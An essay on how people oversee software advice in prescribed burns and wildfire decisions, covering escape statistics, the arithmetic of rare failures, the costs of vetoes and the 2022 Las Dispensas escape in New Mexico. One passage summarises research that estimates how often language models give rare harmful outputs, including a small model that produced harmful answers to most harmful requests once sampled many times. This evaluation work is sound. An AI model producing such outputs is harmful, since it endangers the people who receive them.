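# Human oversight of AI advice when errors are rare, catastrophic and slow to appear, with fire management as the case

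## How burns are decided and what the software advises

A prescribed fire is one that land managers light under a written plan, to reduce fuel or to restore an ecosystem that needs burning. Nearly all prescribed fires stay within their planned limits. When one spreads beyond them and officials declare it a wildfire, fire managers call it an escape. A bad escape can destroy hundreds of homes.

In the United States, two people are mainly responsible for deciding whether to light a prescribed burn. The agency administrator approves the plan and authorises ignition. The burn boss runs the fire on the ground and decides on the day whether to light it. Both depend on weather forecasts and computer models of fire spread, and fire agencies have started to add machine learning. Managers choosing a strategy for a wildfire use many of the same tools.

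The advice is usually good enough that a manager can go years without seeing it fail badly, which makes it hard to learn when to distrust it. Most of the evidence from fire management concerns conventional forecasts and models, so applying those findings to AI requires justification.

### From fuel survey to patrol

American federal agencies plan their burns to minimum standards set by the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), an interagency body. The 2022 edition (NWCG, 2022) divides a burn plan into 21 elements, only a few of which use advice from software.

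Planning a burn begins with the vegetation. The planner records the tons of fuel per acre, how much of the dead wood falls into each size class (twigs dry out in hours, logs over weeks), the depth of the fuel bed and what grows just outside the boundary. The planner then matches these records to fuel models, which are standard descriptions of vegetation that a fire model uses to compute flame length and spread. The planner makes this choice by judgement, before any software runs, and if the chosen fuel model has too little fuel for the site, every later number will be too low. According to NWCG, the fuel problem that planners most often overlook is a load heavier than they expected.

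Planners then model the burn. BehavePlus computes fire behaviour for chosen fuel, moisture and wind conditions. FlamMap maps that behaviour across a landscape, FARSITE simulates how a fire grows, and WindNinja estimates how wind flows over broken terrain. All four are conventional models, not AI. Planners must also model the fuels next to the project area or within reach of its embers, because past escapes often involved a failure to consider those fuels.

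This is the first point where the planner explicitly chooses whether to accept or reject a computed result. NWCG allows planners to override weaknesses in the modelling if they justify the change with empirical evidence or verify it against actual fire behaviour. The rule is sensible, but it slightly favours accepting the output, because a planner who doubts it has to find evidence, whereas accepting it only requires attaching the documentation and waiting for the reviewer.

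The prescription, which draws on the modelling and local experience, sets the ranges of weather, fuel moisture and fire behaviour within which the plan allows burning. A day at the hot, dry and windy end of every range may well be out of prescription even though each reading is within its own range, so NWCG suggests a matrix that shows the predicted fire behaviour for each combination of conditions.

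The planner then rates the burn's complexity as high, moderate or low. The rating is a structured but openly subjective assessment by experienced burn bosses, not a model output, and it determines how senior a burn boss the fire needs. A technical reviewer goes through the whole plan and checks that the fire behaviour calculations are appropriate. The reviewer must be someone other than the planner, must hold or have held a burn boss qualification at the level the fire needs, and can reject a model run that the planner accepted. NWCG recommends that each unit send at least one of its harder plans a year to an outside reviewer.

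The agency administrator signs once to approve the plan and again, normally later, to authorise ignition within a set period. By this stage the administrator gets the modelling second-hand, through the plan and (if they follow NWCG's recommendation) a conversation with the burn boss. An authorisation can become outdated. After a Forest Service burn escaped in New Mexico in 2022, the agency cut the period from weeks or months to 24 hours, as Lohmann reported for Source New Mexico.

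In January 2026 the Interior Department created the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which merges the fire programmes of four land agencies, including the National Park Service. Under its *United States Wildland Fire Service Transition Guidance* (2026), the service now acts as agency administrator for fires on those agencies' lands, which make up a large part of federal land. It completes the technical reviews and signs every ignition authorisation. The land agencies still co-sign the burn plan but no longer sign the authorisation. On national forests, which belong to a different department, the administrator is usually a forest supervisor or district ranger.

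On the day of the burn, the burn boss must obtain either a spot forecast, which meteorologists make on request for one burn site, or a forecast for the local area. The burn boss compares the forecast and the conditions on site with the prescription. The next step is the go/no-go checklist. The NWCG (2025) version covers the prescription, smoke, forecast, crew, equipment and permits, and its last question is whether, in the burn boss's opinion, the crew can carry out the burn as planned. Even if every earlier answer is yes, the burn boss can still call off the burn. This is the clearest point in the process at which a person may overrule the computed advice without producing a better calculation.

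Another version of the form, *Element 2* from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR), begins with the question of whether there is drought or heavy fuel that the prescription did not take into account. If there is, and nobody has reviewed the plan for those conditions, the burn stops. This is a good question because it checks the assumptions behind the prescription, and a reading inside the permitted range means little if that range was based on a wetter year.

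If the answers are all satisfactory, the crew lights a test fire, a small ignition in a representative spot that is easy to control. For the first time that day, the burn boss can compare predicted fire behaviour with real flames from the same fuel. NWCG warns of test fires that misled burn bosses because the crew lit them in cooler or moister places, or before the afternoon heat. The burn boss also learns little from a small test about an ignition from the air, where many fires merge and their heat can overpower the wind.

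After ignition, the crew holds the fire inside its lines, extinguishes the remaining hot spots (mop-up) and patrols until someone declares the fire out. The burn boss must get a new forecast on any day the fire is actively spreading, and uses it to decide how many people to keep on site. A significant number of escapes happen during this phase. NWCG also lists cases in which forecasters had predicted the dangerous weather but nobody told the burn boss.

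### The parallel decision on a lightning fire

When lightning starts a fire in remote country, nobody has a burn plan ready for it. Managers can send crews to put it out at once, or fall back to a ridge or a road and let the fire burn up to that line. *Directive to Standardize Wildland Fire Terminology and Align Systems/Tools* (Christopher, 2026), a memorandum written for the federal Fire Management Board, calls these strategies direct extinguishment and indirect confinement, and counts both as suppression. The Fire Management Board (2026) repeated the definitions in May.

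Confinement can keep crews away from the flames and lets the fire consume fuel that would otherwise feed a later one, but the fire keeps burning for weeks. Federal policy has allowed managers to accept this tradeoff for natural ignitions when the risk is within acceptable limits. The U.S. Forest Service's *USFS Line Officer/Agency Administrator’s Desk Reference for Fire Program Management* (2025) rules out the tradeoff for fires that people cause.

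Managers work through the choice in a decision-support system, software that combines data and models to inform or recommend a decision. The U.S. Forest Service's *Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)* page describes the federal system, WFDSS, as the official record of federal wildfire decisions. An older account from the International Association of Wildland Fire describes the steps. The manager opens maps of fuels and of things worth protecting, then runs a model called FSPro, which draws bands around the fire showing the probability that it will reach each place. The manager marks "management action points", where a change in the fire will trigger a planned response, and records the reasons for the chosen course.

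If a group of cabins sits in a probability band marked 10 per cent, the manager has to decide whether that is too high, given the cabins, the crews available and the value of letting the fire run. A newer part of the system recommends what size of organisation should manage the fire, based on a structured assessment of risk and complexity. The manager can accept that recommendation or choose differently.

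Policy narrowed this choice a great deal in 2026. In April, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told his department to begin the season with a "presumption of a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire (Richards, *Burgum's wildfire mandate*, 2026). Two months earlier, the Fire Management Board had retired the phrase "full suppression" as confusing. Scripps News' *Full suppression* (2026) called the policy a sharp reversal after decades in which agencies had moved towards using fire as a tool. Brian Fennessy, chief of the Wildland Fire Service, defended it in August, during a summer of low snowpack and searing heat across the West. He argues that firefighters, not land agencies, should decide when a fire may burn (Richards, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, 2026). Whatever its merits in a dry year, such a presumption largely settles the strategy before anyone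 runs a model.

### What was in use in 2026

The advice in these two decisions comes in several forms, and they were at very different stages.

| Advice | Who accepts or rejects it | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, including spot forecasts | Burn boss, on each day of ignition or active spread | In use; federal burns require one |
| Fire behaviour models such as BehavePlus, FARSITE and FSPro | Planner and technical reviewer for a burn; administrator for a wildfire | In use; conventional models |
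| Maps of control lines and suppression difficulty | Planners before the season; wildfire managers choosing where to hold a fire | In use |
| Machine-learning detection and prediction | Staff who check alerts and images | Detection in use; AI forecasts of fire and smoke behaviour under test |
| Systems that recommend where to send crews | Officials who divide crews between fires | Research |

Before a fire starts, planners map likely control lines by dividing the landscape into blocks whose edges are roads, ridges or rivers where crews would have a fair chance of stopping a fire. Related maps score how hard and dangerous it would be to fight fire on each piece of ground. In Arizona, control-line maps that planners on the Tonto National Forest had prepared in advance helped shape the strategy for containing a fire near the town of Globe. Some versions of these maps use machine learning, so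 the distinction between "conventional" software and "AI" is already unclear.

The agencies had adopted AI itself mainly to detect and monitor fires. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer (2026), in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*, that it was ingrained in monitoring, detection and the movement of data. Western agencies were using AI cameras, satellite systems and weather-prediction tools to find fires and send crews sooner. Hossain (2026), in *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*, reported that federal agencies also flew drones to map fires and find hot spots, while researchers were still testing AI for forecasting fire and smoke behaviour. The service had proposed a national wildfire intelligence centre for forecasters, fire scientists and data specialists, but nobody had funded it by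 October, according to Schultz (2026) in *Building on Experience for a Fighting Chance Against Wildland Fire*.

The crew-allocation work comes closest to software that recommends actions to officials. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues predict how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression, then use a mathematical model to recommend how to divide crews among the fires. Fallon thought such research had potential, but said, "I don't think we know yet to what degree".

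The service says people remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". Fallon argued to Falconer that a machine lacks thirty years of experience fighting fire and has only the information people give it. A model may have no record that the residents at the end of a road have no cars. This argument is strong for local facts but weaker for rare disasters, because thirty years of fires may include very few of them.

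### Following advice and overriding it

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It can fail in two ways.

One reason a manager may follow bad advice is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. In fire management, a camera that raises no alarm can reassure someone who would otherwise have looked at the smoke. The term applies only when other evidence is available. If a burn boss lights a fire on a wrong forecast and nothing on the ground contradicts it, the mistake is due to bad luck rather than automation bias.

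A manager can also reject good advice. An override is a false veto when it stops an action that would have gone well. A burn boss who cancels a sound burn on a hunch makes a false veto, and will probably never learn that the burn would have gone well.

Much of the advice is a probability or a range, so one outcome cannot show whether it was right. If a model gives a fire a 5 per cent chance of crossing a ridge and the fire crosses it, the estimate may still have been correct.

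### Why fire is a hard case

Escapes are rare, so burn bosses get very little practice at recognising when the advice is wrong. NWCG observes that most burn bosses expect success, and that many of those who had to declare a wildfire felt they lacked an adequate contingency plan. It adds that almost every major prescribed fire disaster involved several failures at once. Any one of those failures may have occurred on other burns that ended without an escape, which would have taught the crew that it was harmless. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, has warned that limited data on rare events can also hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires.

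Some escapes also happen late. Heavy fuel can smoulder out of sight after the crew has gone home and flare up on a windy day, long after the burn boss has judged the burn a success. When a burn is cancelled, no one learns how it would have gone. Researchers call this selective feedback, meaning that people learn the results only of the actions they took.

Cancelling a burn also carries risk. For much of the twentieth century, the Forest Service tried to put out every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported, and the forests filled with debris that fed more dangerous fires (Chaney 2026, *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of*). NWCG tells planners not to assume that doing nothing is the least risky option. In 2026, USDA, which runs the Forest Service, directed it to work on removing barriers to prescribed fire. That same year, Interior told its own crews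 to put out every wildfire.

The harm from a cancelled burn is very hard to trace. An escaped burn can be traced through its date, burn boss and signed authorisation. But if a wildfire runs through an unburned unit ten years after the burn was cancelled, the record will probably list the cause as lightning rather than the cancellation.

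## What a record with few failures can prove

Between 2012 and 2021 the U.S. Forest Service carried out about 50,000 prescribed burns, and 43 of them escaped. For *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compiled that count from the agency's annual summaries. The escape rate was 0.086 per cent, or about one burn in 1,160.

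The Forest Service itself usually quotes a rate almost twice as high. In the foreword to its *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022), then chief Randy Moore wrote that 99.84 per cent of the agency's roughly 4,500 burns a year go according to plan. The remaining 0.16 per cent is about seven burns a year, though another Forest Service statement from 2022 gave the same percentage as "about six escapes per year".

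The gap is too large to be luck. At a rate of 0.16 per cent, 50,000 burns would produce about 80 escapes, and a total as low as 43 would be extremely unlikely. Definitions may explain some of the gap, because GAO counted only declared wildfires, and a burn can depart from its plan in other ways. The periods may also differ. GAO's list has 16 escapes in its first five years and 27 in its last five, so an average over recent years would be higher. Even that rise might be luck, since a constant risk would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The review gives neither a period nor a method for the 99.84 per cent figure, so the gap remains unexplained.

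Both figures probably miss some escaped fires. The review found that crews often declare a wildfire late, apparently because the people responsible expect to get in trouble for declaring one. If a burn boss gets an escaped fire back inside the line without declaring a wildfire, the burn counts as a success in the record.

Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California*, collected records of 310 escapes and 4,679 prescribed burns from 1991 to 2020. They warn against dividing one by the other, which would give an escape rate of 6.6 per cent, some 77 times GAO's rate for the Forest Service. The two numbers come from different databases. Burns on private land that stay under control mostly go unrecorded, while large ones that escape are recorded as wildfires.

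A national rate also combines very different burns. Only five of GAO's 43 escapes happened in the Southern region. In California, Li and colleagues found fewer escapes in areas with more recorded burning, under similar environmental conditions. The national rate of 0.086 per cent is therefore little reassurance to a burn boss working in a forest that has not burned for a century.

None of these figures is an error rate for forecasts or conventional fire models, let alone for AI. A crew can contain a burn despite a bad forecast, and GAO's list of reasons burns escape includes staffing as well as weather forecasting. Still, 0.086 per cent is a reasonable starting point for asking how much a clean record should reassure anyone.

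### Twelve clean burns

Suppose a burn boss has run 12 burns without an escape. If each burn has the same probability p of escaping, independently of the others, the chance of n clean burns in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an escape rate of 0.086 per cent, the chance of 12 clean burns is 99.0 per cent. For a burn boss with ten times that escape rate, it is still 90.2 per cent.

So either kind of burn boss would very probably have a spotless record after 12 burns. An administrator who first thought the two kinds equally likely should, after seeing that record, put the chance of the safer kind at 52 per cent. It would take about 385 clean burns, or 32 years at a dozen a year, for the evidence to favour the safer kind by 20 to 1.

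The only fact about fire in this arithmetic is p, so it also applies to advice, whether from a conventional model or from AI. A manager who has followed a piece of software on 12 burns and seen no harm has learned almost nothing about its worst failures. The manager may know a good deal about its everyday errors, because a forecast that is five degrees too warm shows up the same afternoon.

People trust experienced burn bosses, and they are mostly right to, but that trust rests largely on the record of other people's burns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that someone with no prior knowledge should give a system that has run for any period without failing a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same person should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n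 + 1)/(n + 2). For a burn boss with 12 burns and no escapes, that is 13/14, which leaves a 7 per cent chance that the next burn escapes. Nobody would believe the risk was that high for a qualified burn boss, because tens of thousands of other burns are on record and very few escaped.

Littlewood and Strigini, writing about conventional software, saw a problem with using the record of earlier cases as evidence about a new one. The new case has to resemble the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. A new burn boss has at least met the same qualification standards as the last one, but a new machine-learning tool has far fewer close precedents, so any judgment of it has to depend more on its own few trials.

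### The rule of three

Suppose an agency wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its escape rate is no higher than some value p. It needs a run of clean burns so long that, if the rate were p or worse, the run would have happened less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a rate of 0.086 per cent, it requires about 3,500 burns without an escape. If one burn escapes, the requirement rises to about 5,500.

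The Forest Service lights 3,500 fires in about nine months. But if it spread its burns evenly over its 154 national forests, each would have about 29 a year and would take 120 years to reach 3,500.

Aviation has a much harder version of this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the same formula and considered flight software whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and seeing a single failure among 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

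Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need 16 days of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion standard. Burn advice looks much like this, because a forest needs it a few dozen times a year and a developer could replay thousands of old burns on a computer.

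But somebody has to know the right answer for each test, and GAO's records for the decade contain only 43 escapes to test against. Even if a tool flagged all 43, by the rule of three its miss rate on future escapes could still be as high as 7 per cent. This limit assumes that the developer did not use those 43 fires to build the tool.

One solution is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Designers had to get any further safety from separate, redundant mechanisms. On a burn, the nearest equivalent is a contingency crew that can reach the fire in time even if the model was wrong.

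### Old burns count for less

All of this assumes that every burn has the same chance of escaping, but that chance is changing. The Forest Service's 2022 review predicts that hotter, longer droughts will bring drier fuels and more escapes. It also notes that piles of cut wood now burn for longer and can rekindle after the crew has stopped watching them. Moore said that year that the agency was not sure whether the climate had "outstripped our models or not", according to PNW Ag Network's *prescribed fire processes in national forests*.

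The review judged the conventional models generally capable of handling the changes, and put more of the blame on poor training and poor input data. But even if the models still work, a burn that went without incident in a wet spring twenty years ago is weak evidence about how a burn will go in a drought.

Suppose a burn counts for 10 per cent less as evidence with each year that passes. The average forest carries out 29 burns a year, so its record is worth 29 + 26.1 + 23.5 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 290 burns. Even if no burn ever escaped, the rule of three could never show that the forest's escape rate was below about 1 per cent, which is twelve times the national figure. The 10 per cent is only an assumption, but any steady discount limits how low an escape rate a small unit can prove.

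New evidence is also arriving more slowly. In 2025 the Forest Service burned about half as many acres as in 2023 or 2024, according to OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026).

Software updates are a bigger problem than changes in climate, because a single update can invalidate the old record all at once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. They also stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, so testers cannot simply assume it holds in another.

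This probably applies even more to machine learning, because retraining can change a model's output everywhere at once. If one of the Forest Service's nine regions used an AI tool on all its burns, about 500 a year, a year without an escape would show, at best, that the escape rate was below 0.6 per cent. If the vendor then shipped a retrained version, the region would have to argue that the new tool was similar enough to the old one for any of that record to count.

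### When an override pays

Even if experience can't show which advice to distrust, a burn boss can ask whether vetoing burns is worthwhile on average. Let L be the loss from an escaped burn and B the benefit of a burn that stays inside its lines. Let s be the share of would-be escapes that the overseer vetoes, and f the share of safe burns that the overseer vetoes.

Of all the burns that planners propose, a fraction p would escape. The overseer stops a share s of those and saves L each time. The remaining 1 − p would have gone well, and the overseer stops a share f of those and forfeits B each time. The average gain per proposed burn is therefore

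p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·B

This is positive only if L/B is greater than (1 − p)·f / (p·s).

A very good overseer might stop 80 per cent of the burns that would escape and only 5 per cent of the safe ones. Over the Forest Service's 50,000 burns, that overseer would have prevented about 34 of the 43 escapes and cancelled about 2,500 burns that would have gone fine. Only about one veto in 74 would have been correct. Even this overseer's vetoes would do more good than harm only if an escape does more than 73 times as much harm as a successful burn does good.

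The table gives the gain per 1,000 proposed burns, in units of B. The values of s, f and L/B are illustrative, not measured.

| Overseer and escape rate | L/B = 100 | L/B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% of escapes and 5% of safe burns; rate 0.086% | +19 | +638 |
| Stops 80% of escapes and 10% of safe burns; rate 0.086% | −31 | +588 |
| Stops 40% of escapes and 5% of safe burns; rate 0.086% | −16 | +294 |
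| Stops 80% of escapes and 5% of safe burns; rate 0.16% | +78 | +1,230 |

At a ratio of 100, the value of oversight depends on details that nobody can observe well. Doubling the false vetoes turns a small gain into a loss, and the gain varies fourfold depending on which of the disputed base rates is used. At a ratio of 1,000, even a mediocre overseer is worth having.

The formula applies to a habit of vetoing, but on a particular morning the burn boss also has evidence about that burn, such as a gusty ridge or a forecast that has been wrong since dawn, and can form a rough probability q that it will escape. Stopping is right if q·L exceeds (1 − q)·B, or equivalently if q exceeds B/(L + B). With L/B at 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so the evidence has to make an escape more than eleven times as likely as usual to justify stopping. With L/B at 1,000, the threshold is 0.1 per cent,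 barely above the base rate, so almost any bad sign is enough. If L/B is above about 1,160, the average burn is not worth lighting.

The true ratio is hard to estimate because escapes vary so much in size. The median escape on GAO's list burned 68 acres beyond its boundary, and the mean was about 2,100. In 2022, just after the list ends, two escaped burns in New Mexico merged and burned more than 340,000 acres, nearly four times as much as all 43 escapes on the list combined. Li and colleagues put the cost of suppressing that fire alone at about $100 million. Adding it to the list would raise the mean above 9,000 acres but barely change the median. A manager who estimated L from the ten years before 2022 would have been badly wrong, even with correct arithmetic.

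B is uncertain too. If the crew can come back next week, a veto causes only a short delay, and the effective ratio goes up. If suitable weather comes only a few days a year, as Li and colleagues say it often does, a veto can mean losing the whole season. I don't expect one ratio to suit both a remote meadow and a slope above a town, and an agency shouldn't expect that either.

### What cancelled burns hide

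The overseer in this example is very good at the job but has no way of finding that out. Of every 74 vetoes, one prevents an escape and 73 cancel a burn that would have gone well. This is the most severe form of selective feedback, because all 74 vetoes leave the ground unburned, so no one sees which burn would have escaped.

An agency that logged its cancellations could estimate f without knowing any outcomes. So few burns would escape that nearly every veto must be false, which makes f almost exactly the share of burns that the overseer cancels. The agency could not get s, the share of real dangers that the overseer catches, from that log.

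The burns that go ahead provide only weak evidence about s. With the good overseer in charge, about one lit burn in 5,500 escapes. With someone who cancels 5 per cent of burns at random, the rate stays at one in 1,160. The Forest Service as a whole might detect that difference in a few years if conditions stayed the same. A single burn boss would almost certainly have no escapes in either case, and could believe for a whole career that every cancellation had prevented a disaster.

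Crews can learn a little more from a cancelled burn by checking what the weather did afterwards. If a burn boss cancelled because of a feared wind shift, a nearby weather station will show whether the wind shifted. This tests the reason for the veto, though it can't show whether the crew would have held the fire anyway.

An AI trained on past burns would have the same gap in its data. The archive has no outcomes for days when burn bosses decided not to burn, and if burn bosses have any skill, those days were disproportionately dangerous. A model could therefore perform very well on the archive without having been tested on the dangerous days, when an overseer most needs it.

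### Learning before the disaster

Several methods estimate a failure rate before enough failures have occurred to calculate it directly. Each uses an assumption in place of the missing failures, and some of these assumptions suit fire much better than others.

The simplest method is to count precursors, which are smaller events that can lead to a disaster. Suppose that fire crosses the control line on one burn in 50, and that one crossing in 23 becomes an escape. Multiplying the two gives roughly the national escape rate. The rule of three needs only 150 burns for an event with a rate of 2 per cent, so staff at a busy forest could notice within several years if crossings were becoming more common.

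The 2022 review recommended something similar, that the Forest Service document small problems, or "weak signals". The method assumes that crews report crossings honestly, that they draw the right lesson from them, and that the chance of a crossing becoming an escape stays constant. It also assumes that a crossing precedes each disaster. Sixteen of GAO's 43 escapes came from pile burns, and a pile that smoulders unseen for weeks may show no sign on the day crews are counting crossings.

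A stress test is a way to find the conditions under which a system fails. A planner can run a conventional fire model with stronger wind, drier logs or twice the recorded fuel, and see when the predicted fire crosses the line. This suits physical fire behavior, where more wind and less moisture generally make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it suits software, whose failures tend to come from odd combinations of inputs rather than from one extreme input. They thought stress testing was more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability. An AI tool might handle a gale correctly and fail on a mild day with an unusual mix of grass and slash. A stress test also does not show how often the conditions that cause failure occur, which an overseer needs to know to estimate p.

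Importance sampling deals with that last problem. The tester simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight to correct for the excess. Say extreme wind occurs on one burn day in 1,000, but half of the simulated days have it. Each windy run then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the fire escapes in 20 per cent of the windy runs, those runs add 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.002, or 0.02 per cent, to the estimated escape rate. A few hundred runs chosen this way can give as precise an estimate as many thousands of ordinary ones.

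Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to AI, though not to fire. They showed that a few trials can mislead badly. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, answered 313 harmful requests once each, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer. To need fewer samples, they altered models internally to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered versions and reweighted the results to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

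The reweighting is valid only if the altered model can produce every answer that the original can. A kind of failure that the sampler never generates adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is in real use. Angell and colleagues could get the exact probability of each answer from the language model that produced it, but fire managers have to estimate the joint probability of the wind, the fuel and the crew's mistakes in a burn. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one case may be a poor guide to a similar one.

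Researchers are still improving these estimators. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the failure, instead of using the altered model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods remain fragile for the rarest events and can estimate their probability as zero. This error is especially dangerous for an overseer, who could mistake it for proof of safety.

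The remaining method extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would make a language model produce a forbidden output, even if it had not yet done so. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme value theory predicts a straight line, then extended the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

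The method worked fairly well. When it was used to forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the tests of worst-query risk, it underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. But the researchers assumed that the later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and did not study what happens when the source changes, as it normally does in fire management.

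The method also needs a graded measure of how close each case came to failure. For burns, agencies could record, for example, how far beyond the line embers landed. A record of only whether each burn escaped is useless for this purpose.

GAO's list includes one graded measure, the acres burned outside the boundary, but extrapolating from it depends heavily on how many escapes are included. A power law fitted to the ten largest escapes from 2012 to 2021 implies an escape of 340,000 acres or more about once every 25 years, while one fitted to the six largest implies about one every 90 years. Either estimate would have been a useful warning in 2021, when the largest escape on the list had burned about 21,000 acres.

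## The Las Dispensas burn of 2022

On 6 April 2022 a crew on the Santa Fe National Forest began a planned burn of about 150 acres, one unit of the Las Dispensas prescribed fire, in the hills that supply drinking water to the city of Las Vegas, New Mexico. By late afternoon it had become the Hermit's Peak Fire. Sixteen days later it merged with the Calf Canyon Fire, which began as a pile burn that January, according to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022*. The merged fire burned 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires*. *Wildfire Wednesdays #141* reports that floods off the burned slopes then killed at least three people.

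Most of the public evidence about that day comes from the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022). The agency was investigating itself, and its chief, who ordered the review on 10 May, wanted the final text within three weeks. The review is still frank and includes enough of the forecasts, readings and calculations for a reader to check some of the conclusions. All the advice the crew relied on came from conventional forecasts and fire models. The review mentions AI only among the tools that the reviewers suggest for future burns.

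### From plan to wildfire

District staff wrote the burn plan in 2019. The district ranger, who was the agency administrator for the burn, approved it in January 2020 and again in October 2021. In March 2022 the district put off its planned ignitions because the wind was too strong or the wood too wet, so the team was willing to wait for suitable conditions. On 24 March the ranger authorised ignition for any day in April.

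Much of what went wrong on the day involved spot fires, which start when embers land beyond the main fire.

| Time, 6 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:53 | The National Weather Service issues the spot forecast |
| 11:34 | The crew lights the test fire |
| 12:34 | The burn boss reports the test a success and ignition continues |
| 13:35 | First small spot fire; the crew puts it out |
| 14:26 | A larger spot fire; the crew stops it at a quarter of an acre |
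| 15:45 | Ignition resumes on the northern side after a pause |
| 15:55 | Several spot fires; all ignition stops |
| 16:06 | The burn boss reports a dozen or so spot fires and asks for backup |
| 16:30 | Fire runs uphill through the tree crowns |
| 16:38 | Dispatch passes on the burn boss's advice to declare a wildfire, and the ranger does so |

These times come from the review. In the burn boss's own log, which the U.S. Forest Service (2022) released, the test fire is 13 minutes later.

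During the pause before 15:45, the people in charge could find out little. The firing boss on the northern side had stopped lighting because the wind kept shifting. He radioed the holding boss, whose job was to keep the fire inside the line, several times and got no answer. Some of the crew were using their own radio channel, and a squad leader eventually reached the holding boss on it. The holding boss reported that all was well, and the firing boss's trainee then restarted ignition. By the time the firing boss told the igniters to wait, they had already carried fire to the foot of the slope.

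The backup crews were at a training event in Taos, about 70 miles away according to Wildfire Today's *Report released for the prescribed fire that led to the Hermits Peak* and nearly two hours away according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Findings in fire report ‘incredibly disturbing’* (2022). The crews could not have arrived before the fire reached the tree crowns.

### The crew calculation

The planners used BehavePlus to work out how many people they needed, and they described the method in the burn plan, which follows the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Prescribed Fire Plan Template* (2018). They ran fuel models 8 to 11, which cover forest litter and light logging debris. They then took the fastest spread rate from model 9 or 10 and looked up how many people it would take to build control line at that speed.

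The fire's calculated rate of spread was 22.8 chains an hour, or about 25 feet a minute (a chain is 66 feet). The plan called for crews that could clear line faster than that. This sounds reasonable, because a crew that works faster than the fire advances should be able to contain it.

An escaped fire has two flanks, and CONTAIN, the BehavePlus module that simulates a crew trying to surround a growing fire, assumes that the crew splits between them. Each flank therefore gets only half the line, as the training exercise *Modeling for Containment* (2025) explains. A crew that builds 22.8 chains an hour advances at 11.4 up each side while the front of the fire moves at 22.8, so it never catches up. If it starts from behind, it needs more than 22.8 on each side, or about 46 in total. The reviewers' own CONTAIN calculation gave at least 48, under the most optimistic assumptions. Omitting the second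 flank therefore explains nearly all of the gap between 22.8 and 48.

The U.S. Forest Service reviewers also thought the plan should have included fuel model 2, which represents grass under open trees, and fuel model 12, which represents heavier cut debris. Their comparison chart shows fire in a 25-mile-an-hour wind spreading at around 20 chains an hour in model 10, 36 in model 12 and 114 in model 2.

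The planners could have known in 2019 about the grass they omitted. Crews had thinned the forest in 2008, which let in light and allowed grass to grow, and a national fuel map based on 2014 data already showed a good deal of model 2 in the unit. The heavier debris, also omitted, arrived only in the summer of 2021, when contractors cleared the control lines, dragged the cut wood at least 66 feet into the unit and left it up to two feet deep. It had been on the ground for about three months when the ranger approved the plan again.

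If crews had to outrun a fire in model 2 on both flanks, they would need about 228 chains an hour, ten times the plan's figure. That is an upper bound for that day, since the strongest gust the lookout recorded was 15 miles an hour. But the prescription allowed wind of 25 miles an hour, so the plan permitted burning on days when its crew requirement could be that far too low.

### How the error got through

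Agency policy didn't require CONTAIN. But the complexity analysis, the form used to rate the burn's complexity, cited CONTAIN runs for all four fuel models as partial evidence that 18 people would be enough. The reviewers found that nobody had made those runs.

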